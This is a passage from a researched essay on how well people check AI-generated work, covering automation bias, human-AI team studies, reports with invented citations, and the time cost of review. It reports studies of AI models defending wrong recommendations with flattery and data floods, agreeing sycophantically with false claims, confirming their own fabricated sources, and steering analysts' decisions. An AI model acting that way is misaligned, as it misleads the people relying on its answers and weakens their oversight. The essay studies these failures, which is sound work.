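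In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had got it right. This helped a good deal:

| Share of questions answered correctly | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

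People who received payment and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, about twice as often as the others. But they also did much better than the others when working without AI, and they still scored almost 19 points lower when the AI was wrong than when they worked alone. The third experiment's figures for work without AI are less precise because they come from one question per person. The consultant also has a financial reason to be right, but nobody tells her after each page whether she has missed something.

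These were short puzzles with a single correct answer, and most participants had no professional reputation to protect. Checking a market report takes longer, but a consultant can look up the market size, while participants had nowhere to look up the price of the ball. However, anyone can check the bat-and-ball answer with simple addition, and most reports can't be checked that easily.

### Are people and AI better together?

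Experiments on wrong advice leave out cases where the AI is right and a person would have been wrong. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) addressed this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They used a demanding standard, asking whether a person working with an AI outperformed the better of the two working alone. If a doctor alone is right 70% of the time, an AI alone 90%, and the doctor with the AI 80%, the pair does worse than the AI alone, even though the AI helped the doctor.

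On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision tasks, where people choose among options, such as whether an image is real or fake. The combinations did significantly better in creation tasks, such as writing text, than in decision tasks. In creation tasks they beat the better of the two on average, but that gain could be due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

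People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. A person adds most when she knows enough to tell which of the AI's answers to reject, which fits Mollick's advice to work in one's own field.

Writing the heat-pump report with an assistant is a creation task, while checking it is mostly a series of decisions about whether to accept a figure, a source or an argument. If the pattern carries over, the consultant is more likely to get good results from drafting with AI than from judging its output. But most of the experiments took place before chatbots were widely used, and many used programs that did a single task, such as classifying images.

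Later trials with language models have had mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six cases in an hour. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. It seems the doctors often failed to get good advice from the model or did not take it, which is the opposite of overreliance.

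*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks. It also cites recent work suggesting that the benefits may be greater when doctors are trained in AI or the workflow is designed for collaboration. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, distinguish simple tasks, where people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, from complex tasks, where the evidence is more mixed. In some clinical settings, people and AI together have done better than individual experts or AI systems alone.

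These trials make it hard to defend human review by arguing that two checks must be better than one, but they don't justify removing the reviewer. An AI that scores higher on average can still occasionally make a mistake that a competent person never would, and average scores don't distinguish that mistake from a harmless one.

### Published reports with invented references

Consulting and accounting firms have more resources for checking than almost anyone else who uses an assistant, yet some have published fabrications. The best-known case is a report that Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

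Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem. One reference credited a law professor he knew of with a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, and Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

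Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a health-workforce plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, published in May 2025. In November, journalists found that the plan cited research papers that did not exist. Deloitte said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations, and stood by the plan's conclusions.

More cases followed in 2026. *AI Output* (Hom, 2026), published in August on the website of the Institute of Internal Auditors, mentions headlines about "a few well-known accounting firms" that had published AI fabrications, including sources that did not exist. The firms' human reviewers had not caught the problem. Hom, who works at the insurer MetLife, does not name the firms.

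These cases show that large firms with established review procedures can miss the errors that are easiest to check, but the cases can't show how often this happens. Nobody outside the firms knows how many reports they wrote with AI or how many fabrications their reviewers removed before publication.

Like the court cases on Charlotin's list, the reports that become public are a biased sample. Anyone can read a government report, so a specialist like Rudge can notice a citation to a book that he knows doesn't exist, but most consulting reports go to one client. If the heat-pump report left out the end of the subsidy, the client might lose a great deal of money and blame the market, and journalists would be unlikely to write about it.

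### What employees admit

Surveys cover private work that never makes the news. The largest on this subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

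The 66% includes people who did this once and people who do it every day. It also includes output that hardly needs checking, such as a suggested meeting title, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of AI-assisted work goes unchecked. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to admit to carelessness, so the true figure may be higher.

The 56% is harder to interpret because employees can only report mistakes they know they made, and the doctors in Biro's experiment mostly thought the drafts they had just sent were safe. An employee who checks her work carefully may therefore report more mistakes than one who never checks.

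## Why do errors get past people who are trying to find them?

Most of the doctors who edited AI-drafted replies to patients missed errors that they had the knowledge to catch. Lack of knowledge explains only some of the errors that people miss in AI output. Other causes affect even people who know their subject and are trying hard, and at least one of those causes gets worse as the AI improves.

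### Attention

Psychologists studied this problem long before people reviewed chatbots' work, in chemical plants and aircraft where a computer handled routine control and a human operator watched it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are badly suited to this job. She drew on experiments in which volunteers watched a display for rare signals, and concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Her conclusion is somewhat too strong, since the volunteers in the original experiments, by Norman Mackworth, got worse over time but still noticed most of the signals.

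Bainbridge also doubted that managers could force operators to pay attention. Managers commonly made them keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A consultant can likewise tick off the 60 figures in her heat-pump report without noticing what they are. Operators were better at noticing odd values in the variables they used to control the plant themselves. By analogy, the consultant would be more likely to question the market size if she had to calculate something from it.

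In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the later research and attributed both complacency (poor monitoring of a system one trusts) and automation bias to how people divide their attention. People usually have other things to do, so they attend less to whatever has been working well. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers did simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 80% when it varied. Volunteers who had nothing else to do caught nearly all the failures.

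Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent it. A report is easier to monitor than an engine, because the consultant can put it down and go back to a page later. But if she reads it between client calls, she is in much the same position as the busy volunteers.

### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Someone who almost never finds anything gives up each search sooner and needs stronger evidence before reporting a find. Later experiments found that some of these misses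 were accidental key presses, which people corrected when they had the chance, but allowing corrections did not always eliminate the effect.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, and this also affects professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test mammograms to the normal work of a breast-screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the test images, compared with about 12% when they read the same images in a session where half of the cases were cancers.

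Nobody has shown an effect of exactly this size for reports written by AI, but an invented example shows how it could matter. Suppose a report contains 200 claims, 2% of which are wrong, and the reviewer finds 70% of the errors. A better model gets only 0.5% of the claims wrong, but the reviewer, who now sees few errors, finds only 40% of them.

| Illustrative report with 200 claims | Older model | Better model, less attentive reviewer | Better model, equally attentive reviewer |
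|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Share the reviewer finds | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Errors left, on average | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance that she finds them all | 24% | 40% | 70% |

The 24% is 0.7 to the fourth power, which assumes that finding one error doesn't affect her chance of finding another. The better model makes a quarter as many errors, but half as many remain after her review, so the client still gets a better report. The reviewer used to remove 2.8 errors per report on average, and now she removes 0.4. She finds nothing in three reports out of five, which gives her a reason to read the next one faster.

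The fall from 70% to 40% is steeper than in either search experiment, so the example is probably pessimistic. If her detection rate fell only to 55%, she would miss 0.45 errors. Naito expects the same general pattern, with reviewers putting less effort into judging content as models improve, mostly by checking less.

### Fluent text

People tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to read. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed volunteers statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. The volunteers judged the easily read statements true slightly more often. This effect probably matters most when the reader has little other evidence. AI text is nearly always easy to read, whether or not it is accurate.

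Polished writing can hide bad methods as well as false statements. Observer's *The A.I. Risk Nobody Audits* (2026) points out that an AI assistant writes up a weak survey as smoothly as a strong one. Every number on the resulting slides can be correct even if the survey went to the wrong customers or used 40 people to represent a whole market segment.

Fluent business advice may also lack the warnings that would make a reader question it. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent models six cases in which two things rose or fell together but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models pointed this out and withheld judgement in 91.7% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. When asked for practical advice, they did so in only 6.7% to 18.3%. All six cases were about companies adopting generative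 AI, so the figures may differ for other subjects. But a request for a market report is a request for practical advice, so the consultant may well get the 20% growth rate with no warning that something other than demand could have caused it.

### What a finished draft hides

A finished draft also influences what its reviewer thinks about. She checks the market size on page 3 because the draft includes one, but she may not think about what the draft leaves out. Psychologists call the influence of a starting point on later judgements anchoring. Most experiments on anchoring use numbers, but an older study of car trouble is more relevant to omissions.

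People checking a list can overlook what it leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, including a branch for "all other problems", and asked how often each was the cause. Some people saw a version without several major branches, such as the ignition system. If they had noticed the gaps, the share they gave to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to nearly half, but it rose to only about 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. The 20-page report has a similar gap. It leaves out the end of the subsidy, and its neat list of market risks makes the omission harder to notice.

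A draft also contains choices that the reviewer never made. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional farm cooperative's advisory programme. They had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. Anthropic had set each agent to favour one of the two options, chosen by coin toss, and to argue for it persuasively without distorting the data.

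The analysts chose their agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about half expected if the agents had no influence. Some already had an opinion before they consulted the agent. They abandoned that opinion 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other option, but only 6% of the time when it favoured the same one. Afterwards, 52% thought of the final recommendation as mostly their own, but the agent had influenced this group's decisions about as much as everyone else's.

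The analysts who followed the agent made no error, since both options were reasonable, and Anthropic had deliberately made the agents more one-sided than usual. But the experiment shows that people may barely notice when an assistant changes their minds. The agents had less influence on the last question, whether to expand the programme. 54% of analysts were in favour when the agent recommended it, and 36% when it advised against. By then the analysts could compare calculated results with a fixed threshold. The consultant might protect her judgement in a similar way by deciding, before she opens the report, what growth rate would justify entering the market.

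### Leaving one's own field without noticing

Yang and Ma use the term "Professional Domain Drift" for cases in which people rely on AI reasoning in a neighbouring field that they can't reliably judge, although their general professional experience makes it feel familiar. A reviewer who knows that she doesn't understand subsidy law can ask a lawyer, but Yang and Ma are more worried about the reviewer who doesn't realise that she needs one. Many safeguards depend on users recognising the limits of their competence, and Yang and Ma argue that users fail to do this in such cases.

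Nothing in the heat-pump report shows the consultant where her expertise ends. A paragraph about distributors, which she can judge, leads into one about building regulations, which she can't, and both sound equally confident. If she had to write the second paragraph herself, she would get stuck and realise that she didn't know enough, but she can read it without getting stuck.

This explanation is plausible, but Yang and Ma tested only whether models adjust their answers to a description of the user's expertise, and did not observe people drifting. Older evidence on self-assessment is consistent with the explanation. Justin Kruger and David Dunning (1999) found that people in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at about the 12th percentile but estimated that they were at about the 62nd. Critics attribute part of that gap to a statistical artefact, since people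 with very low scores have little room to underestimate themselves.

A survey cited by Observer offers some evidence of the problem in companies. Of the 154 American market-research professionals surveyed, 92% said that people outside their organisation's research department were producing and acting on AI findings without anyone checking the methods. The article author's own firm produced the survey, and market researchers have an interest in saying that others can't do their job, but they are also among the few people who could recognise bad methods.

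Bainbridge described a harder version of the problem. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, it gives a person an impossible task, in her view, by asking them to judge whether each decision is correct. They can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable. This may apply to the statistical forecast on page 12 of the heat-pump report if the consultant used the assistant because she couldn't produce the forecast herself. It doesn't yet apply to the whole report.

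### Confidence in the assistant

People check less when they expect the answer to be right. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 real tasks and reported whether and how they had thought critically about each. Those who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

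The workers also said they spent less effort finding information and more verifying it, and that they put more effort into fitting the AI's answer to the problem than into solving it. Lee and colleagues see this as a move from doing the task to overseeing it.

These findings are all self-reported. Somebody who accepts a false figure without thinking may not remember doing so, and the survey did not measure how many errors people caught. The correlation also does not show that confidence causes carelessness, because workers may trust the AI most with easy tasks, such as shortening an email, where they can reasonably check less. Still, the pattern fits the control-room experiments, in which people stopped watching the systems that seemed most reliable.

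### When the reviewer argues with the assistant

A consultant who doubts a figure will often ask the assistant about it. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when BCG consultants did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. This seems to be the same problem that GPT-4 got wrong in the jagged-frontier experiment.

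Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants, while Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes 72 who tried to validate the AI's output. Most likely, 244 used GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it. If so, about 70% never challenged it in the chat, which may be a bigger problem than anything in its replies.

The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* reports 132 validation attempts, in which consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or simply disagreed. The researchers then coded GPT-4's replies using Aristotle's three kinds of persuasion. They counted apologies and displays of careful calculation as appeals to credibility (ethos), comparisons and precise figures as appeals to logic (logos), and praise or talk of "we" as appeals to emotion (pathos).

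Walsh describes three stages. When first challenged, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it offered more apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the same recommendation. After further questions, it used a wider mixture of all three kinds of appeal. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the replies included large amounts of unrequested data and analysis.

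Suppose the consultant asks whether the heat-pump market is really worth €420 million. A reply of this kind would contain thanks for the question, an apology for any confusion, a table of figures for five neighbouring countries and the same €420 million estimate. She would have five more figures to check and still no evidence for the original one.

Skills4Good AI, which sells training in checking AI output, claims that the pattern held in all 132 attempts "without exception". But the categories are so broad that even a reply that admitted the error, showed the right calculation and thanked the consultant would contain appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. Counting appeals doesn't show whether GPT-4 kept the wrong recommendation, which is what matters, or whether its reply changed the consultant's mind. Consultants with GPT-4 got this kind of problem wrong more often than those without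 it, but many of them may have accepted its first answer without challenging it.

Downes (2026), a Canadian education writer, objects that the study used OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4. This objection is serious, since developers have replaced GPT-4 several times. He also doubts that the business case has a correct answer. If it doesn't, GPT-4's arguments supported a reasonable opinion. This objection seems weaker, at least if the case is the one from the earlier experiment, because most of the consultants who worked on that case without AI reached the intended answer.

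Newer models can be persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 participants discussed political issues with one of 19 models, including GPT-4.5. According to The Decoder, models that flooded people with facts and evidence were 27% more convincing than models with basic prompts. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This supports the idea that a long reply full of data can persuade people even when it is wrong. But the researchers had instructed these models to persuade, and GPT-4 had no such instruction in the BCG study.

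In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, and people rated the misleading version as more informative and more collaborative. Instructing the models to use only accurate information greatly reduced the effect, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

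People may also defend their views less against a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. A consultant who stops arguing for that reason may also stop thinking of counterarguments.

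*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that these strong experimental effects haven't appeared in the real world. That is a good reason to doubt predictions about AI persuasion in elections, where most people can ignore a chatbot. It is less reason to think a reviewer won't be persuaded, because the reviewer has already chosen to talk to the chatbot.

### When the assistant gives way

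Models can also make the opposite mistake and agree with a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Ferrazzi and Smith, in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*, cite a Stanford study in which 11 models endorsed users' behaviour towards other people much more often than humans did. Users often preferred the more agreeable models.

Inc. Russia describes a study in which University of Arizona researchers tested seven older models with 100 false statements, such as "all spiders are venomous to humans". They repeated each statement up to 50 times in one conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 accepted 3 of the 100 at first and 18 by the end, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted almost none. The researchers then tried 33 increasingly forceful objections. Most models agreed with the false statements less often, but DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2%. Some of its replies were sarcastic,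 so it wasn't always clear whether they expressed agreement.

None of these experiments repeats the BCG task with a 2026 model, so it isn't clear which failure is more common now. Either failure makes arguing with the assistant a poor way to check its answer. When the consultant objects to a market size, a sycophantic model may replace a correct figure with a wrong one, or a model may produce more reasons to believe a wrong figure. She can't tell from the reply alone which has happened, so she has to open the table.

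### Asking the model to check itself

Asking the assistant whether its report is correct gives the model no new information unless it also looks something up. If the user asks in the same chat, the model's input also includes the report itself. A model that invented a trade-association survey may then confirm that the survey is real, for the same reason it wrote it, which is that the survey is plausible.

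Philippe Laban and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of question in *Are You Sure?*. They gave models tasks with known answers and then challenged each response, whether it was right or wrong. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 17%. Newer models may change their answers less often, but that alone doesn't make a second answer more informative than the first.

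Models can also be biased towards answering yes. The Brighter Side's *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes a study in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research had supported each of 719 business hypotheses. In 2025, GPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time, but it recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. Those figures imply that at least three-quarters of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered yes would have scored nearly as well. The researchers asked each question ten times, and for more than a quarter of the hypotheses at least one answer was wrong. GPT-5 mini is a small, cheap model, so a leading model would probably do better.

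Some self-checks do help. Okumura asked the models in his experiment to reconsider their practical advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", and between 71.4% and 100% of the new answers, depending on the model, contained the missing caution. When the researchers in the Arizona study showed the models their answers again, four of the models corrected every false statement they had accepted. But in both cases the researchers already knew what was wrong. Okumura named the type of problem in his prompt, and the Arizona researchers asked only about false answers, so a model that withdrew everything would have scored perfectly.

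A specific criticism from the assistant is more useful to the consultant than its approval. If it replies that the 20% growth rate may depend on a subsidy, she can look up when the subsidy ends. She still has to search for citation 9 even if it replies that all 15 citations are accurate.

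## When does checking cost more than the AI saves?

The consultant's report has 60 figures and 15 citations. Looking them all up at two minutes each would take her two and a half hours, and she still wouldn't have examined the reasoning or thought about what is missing. Whether the assistant saves her any time depends on how long the report would have taken without it, and on what happens if she misses a mistake.

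### Trying the AI first

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested models from OpenAI, where they work, and from its competitors on realistic tasks from 44 occupations. They also estimated how much time an expert could save by trying a model first. She asks the model for the work, reviews it and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task herself. Let *M* be the time it takes to get the output, *R* the time to review it, *H* the time to do the task by hand, and *w* the chance that the output is acceptable. On average she spends

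*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

Suppose the consultant needs a short briefing on one competitor, which would take her 240 minutes to write herself (*H*). Getting a draft from the assistant takes 5 minutes (*M*), reviewing it takes 45 (*R*), and six drafts in ten are acceptable (*w* = 0.6). If she writes the briefing herself whenever the draft is unacceptable, she spends 5 + 45 + 0.4 × 240 = 146 minutes on average, which saves her about an hour and a half. The assistant saves time whenever *w* is above (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is 0.21 here. Even if she had to discard three drafts out of four, she would save 10 minutes on average.

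The threshold is so low because reviewing the briefing takes much less time than writing it. On GDPval's 220 public tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 finished about 90 times as fast as the experts, but graders preferred its work to a human expert's only 39% of the time. Trying GPT-5 first would have made an expert 1.12 times as fast. The older GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time and would have slowed her down. Newer models presumably win more often, but even a model that always won would make her only about 3.6 times as fast, because she would still spend an average of 109 minutes reviewing each task.

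These estimates assume a high standard, that the expert redoes everything worse than a human expert's version. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and most of the rest usable. If that holds for all the work that didn't win, only about 18% of GPT-5's output was unfit for use. An expert who accepted everything else would have been about 2.2 times as fast, so the saving depends heavily on how good the work has to be.

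The 109 minutes is an imperfect measure of checking time. Graders were ranking two or more pieces of work, so their time may include reading the human's version. A grader can also pick the better of two reports without finding every error in either. Getting the output takes longer in an office, where a worker normally has to work out background that GDPval's prompts already contained. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses a fuller record of the same 220 tasks, in which an expert's time with AI includes setup, prompting, monitoring, waiting, review and correction.

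After a bad draft, the expert could ask for another instead of doing the task herself. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that if she kept asking until she got an acceptable one, she would be 1.39 times as fast with GPT-5 as without AI, but less than half as fast with GPT-4o, since she would have to review every failure. This assumes each attempt has the same chance of success. A task the model has just failed is probably harder than average, although a better prompt may help.

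### A reviewer who misses things

So far the reviewer has recognised every bad draft. Real reviewers don't. In the experiments described earlier, managers caught about 41% of planted errors and doctors about a third. Suppose the consultant catches a share *d* of the bad drafts and each one she misses costs *L* minutes. Her average cost becomes

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*dH* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*)*L*.

If she catches 70% of bad drafts, and each miss takes 1,200 minutes to put right (20 hours of correcting the briefing, apologising and redoing whatever the client based on it), the total is 50 + 67 + 144 = 261 minutes. Writing the briefing herself would have been faster. The two approaches take the same time when a miss takes about 1,020 minutes, or 17 hours, to put right.

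The table shows the average cost of a briefing, in minutes, for other values. Writing it by hand costs 240.

| Cost of each missed bad draft | Catches 40% | Catches 70% | Catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 minutes | 160 | 153 | 148 |
| 1,200 minutes | 376 | 261 | 184 |
| 5,000 minutes | 1,288 | 717 | 336 |

If missing a bad draft wastes five hours, the assistant saves time even for a careless reviewer. If it wastes about 83 hours, or two weeks of work, even a reviewer who catches nine bad drafts in ten loses time by using the assistant. An invented case that a lawyer fails to catch could easily waste that much time, but a clumsy internal summary almost never would.

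The detection rate in the experiments counts individual errors, so it isn't quite the share of bad drafts she catches. A draft with four errors gives her four chances to become suspicious, so she may catch a larger share of bad drafts than of individual errors.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If she wrongly rejected one good draft in ten, she would spend an average of 14 more minutes per briefing on unnecessary rewrites.

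It also leaves out her own mistakes, and this omission matters more. If more than about 2.5% of the briefings she writes by hand contain an equally costly mistake, using the assistant is again the better choice, even counting the mistakes she makes when she rewrites its drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they too ignored bad human work and the time someone would normally spend reviewing it.

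Rewriting the whole briefing is also a drastic way to correct a wrong figure that might take ten minutes to fix. If repairs took an hour on average instead of four, the total would fall from 261 minutes to 211. Using AI for a briefing like this one could therefore save or lose time, depending mostly on numbers that few people have measured in their own work.

### Developers who thought they were faster

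People are poor at estimating those numbers from experience. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR, a research organisation that studies AI capabilities. The researchers asked 16 programmers to list 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, then randomly decided whether AI could be used for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

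The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. But in the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues analysed, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took only about 9% of the time. Checking alone therefore probably doesn't explain the slowdown, though the 9% may understate the time spent checking, since the researchers counted testing and debugging separately. The programmers also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and doing nothing visible on the screen.

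This was a difficult setting for AI because the projects were large and had strict standards, and their programmers knew things about the code that nobody had written down. The consultant's own field may be similar, since someone who could write a good briefing from memory has less to gain from a draft. The tools were from early 2025 and have improved a lot since.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment from August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have made no difference or slowed the programmers slightly.

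METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because programmers had come to depend on AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without it, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged others. It thinks the true speed-up in early 2026 was probably larger than the results show. The 19% slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools, but the gap between people's estimates and their measured times is still a good reason to time a few jobs.

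People have since reported larger gains from AI. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Time lost to checking could explain some of the difference between speed and value, or people may be using AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before.

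### Twice the code for each reviewer

The programmers in METR's trial mostly dealt with the AI's output themselves, but in a company, much of the extra work goes to someone else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review and then added to the product.

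The company reached its target after ten months. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code each reviewer had to read probably more than doubled.

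| | Before the mandate | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had read everything as carefully as before, they would probably have found more to comment on. However, a reviewer can read carefully and still have nothing to add, especially if an AI tool has already pointed out the problems.

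Among pull requests that people did comment on, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours from start to finish at the end of the study, compared with about 63 before the increase. The company kept up by letting more code skip human review, not by reviewing faster.

So far this seems to have done little visible harm. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes after they started using AI. In the week after an AI-written pull request, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other pull requests, but also almost 5 points more likely to submit a new feature. This suggests that these developers were doing more work overall rather than spending a larger share of it on repairs. The AI reviewers may have done a good job, or the earlier human reviews may have caught fewer serious problems than people assumed. He and colleagues warn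 that these measures miss many defects, outages and maintenance problems, which may take longer to appear.

The company let developers choose when to start using AI, so the study can't establish exactly how much of the extra code was due to AI. Its main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. Other firms would probably see a smaller increase, because this company didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

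### Leaving the checking to a colleague

The company's target counted merged pull requests but not the reviewers' time. Offices without targets can have the same problem when one person prompts an assistant and another has to deal with the result.

In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves its recipient to repair or complete it. They surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, and 40% said they had received some in the previous month. Recipients reported spending an average of nearly two hours dealing with each piece. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each person affected, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. About half the recipients thought less of the sender's ability.

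The survey is decent evidence that many people have this experience, but its figures are rough, and the $9 million is little more than a guess. The survey was not a random sample of workers, and people with a grievance about AI may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, remember how often this had happened and estimate how much time they had spent dealing with it. Colleagues sent each other bad work before chatbots existed, and the survey can't show how much of the two hours is new. BetterUp also sells coaching to employers, so it benefits if they worry about how their staff work together.

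The briefing shows why workslop can spread even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose a junior analyst has the assistant write it and forwards the draft without reading it, which takes him 5 minutes instead of 240. The consultant spends 45 minutes reviewing it. On average, she spends another 67 minutes rewriting the bad drafts she catches, and the firm or its client loses a further 144 to the ones she misses. The total is 21 minutes more than if the analyst had written the briefing by hand, but he has saved nearly four hours of his own time.

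He also has a reason to write too many briefings. When a briefing took four hours, he would write one only if somebody needed it. Now that one takes five minutes, it seems worth sending even if it might be only slightly useful, although each one still takes up more than four hours of other people's time on average. Economists call this an externality, because the burden falls on people other than the one who decides how much to produce. Factories that could pollute a river for free polluted too much for the same reason.

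A manager can reduce the problem by having the analyst review his own drafts before sending them, or by counting the reviewer's time when she judges his output. Neither is possible when the drafts come from strangers. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and Naito notes that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites evidence from patent offices that examiners who get less time for each application search less, approve more, and let through more invalid patents. This suggests that a reviewer's detection rate falls as the workload grows, so the formula shouldn't treat it as fixed.

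Naito shows that if the load on reviewers grows by 30% a year, an illustrative rate, doubling their number once delays the point at which it overwhelms them by only 2.6 years. He therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review. He would score each submission by features that are easy to count, such as its length and number of references, and make people who exceed their share wait. Waiting could hurt an honest inventor more than a company with many staff, but a limit makes the sender bear some of the burden of review, which hiring more reviewers doesn't.

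### Will verification always be the expensive part?

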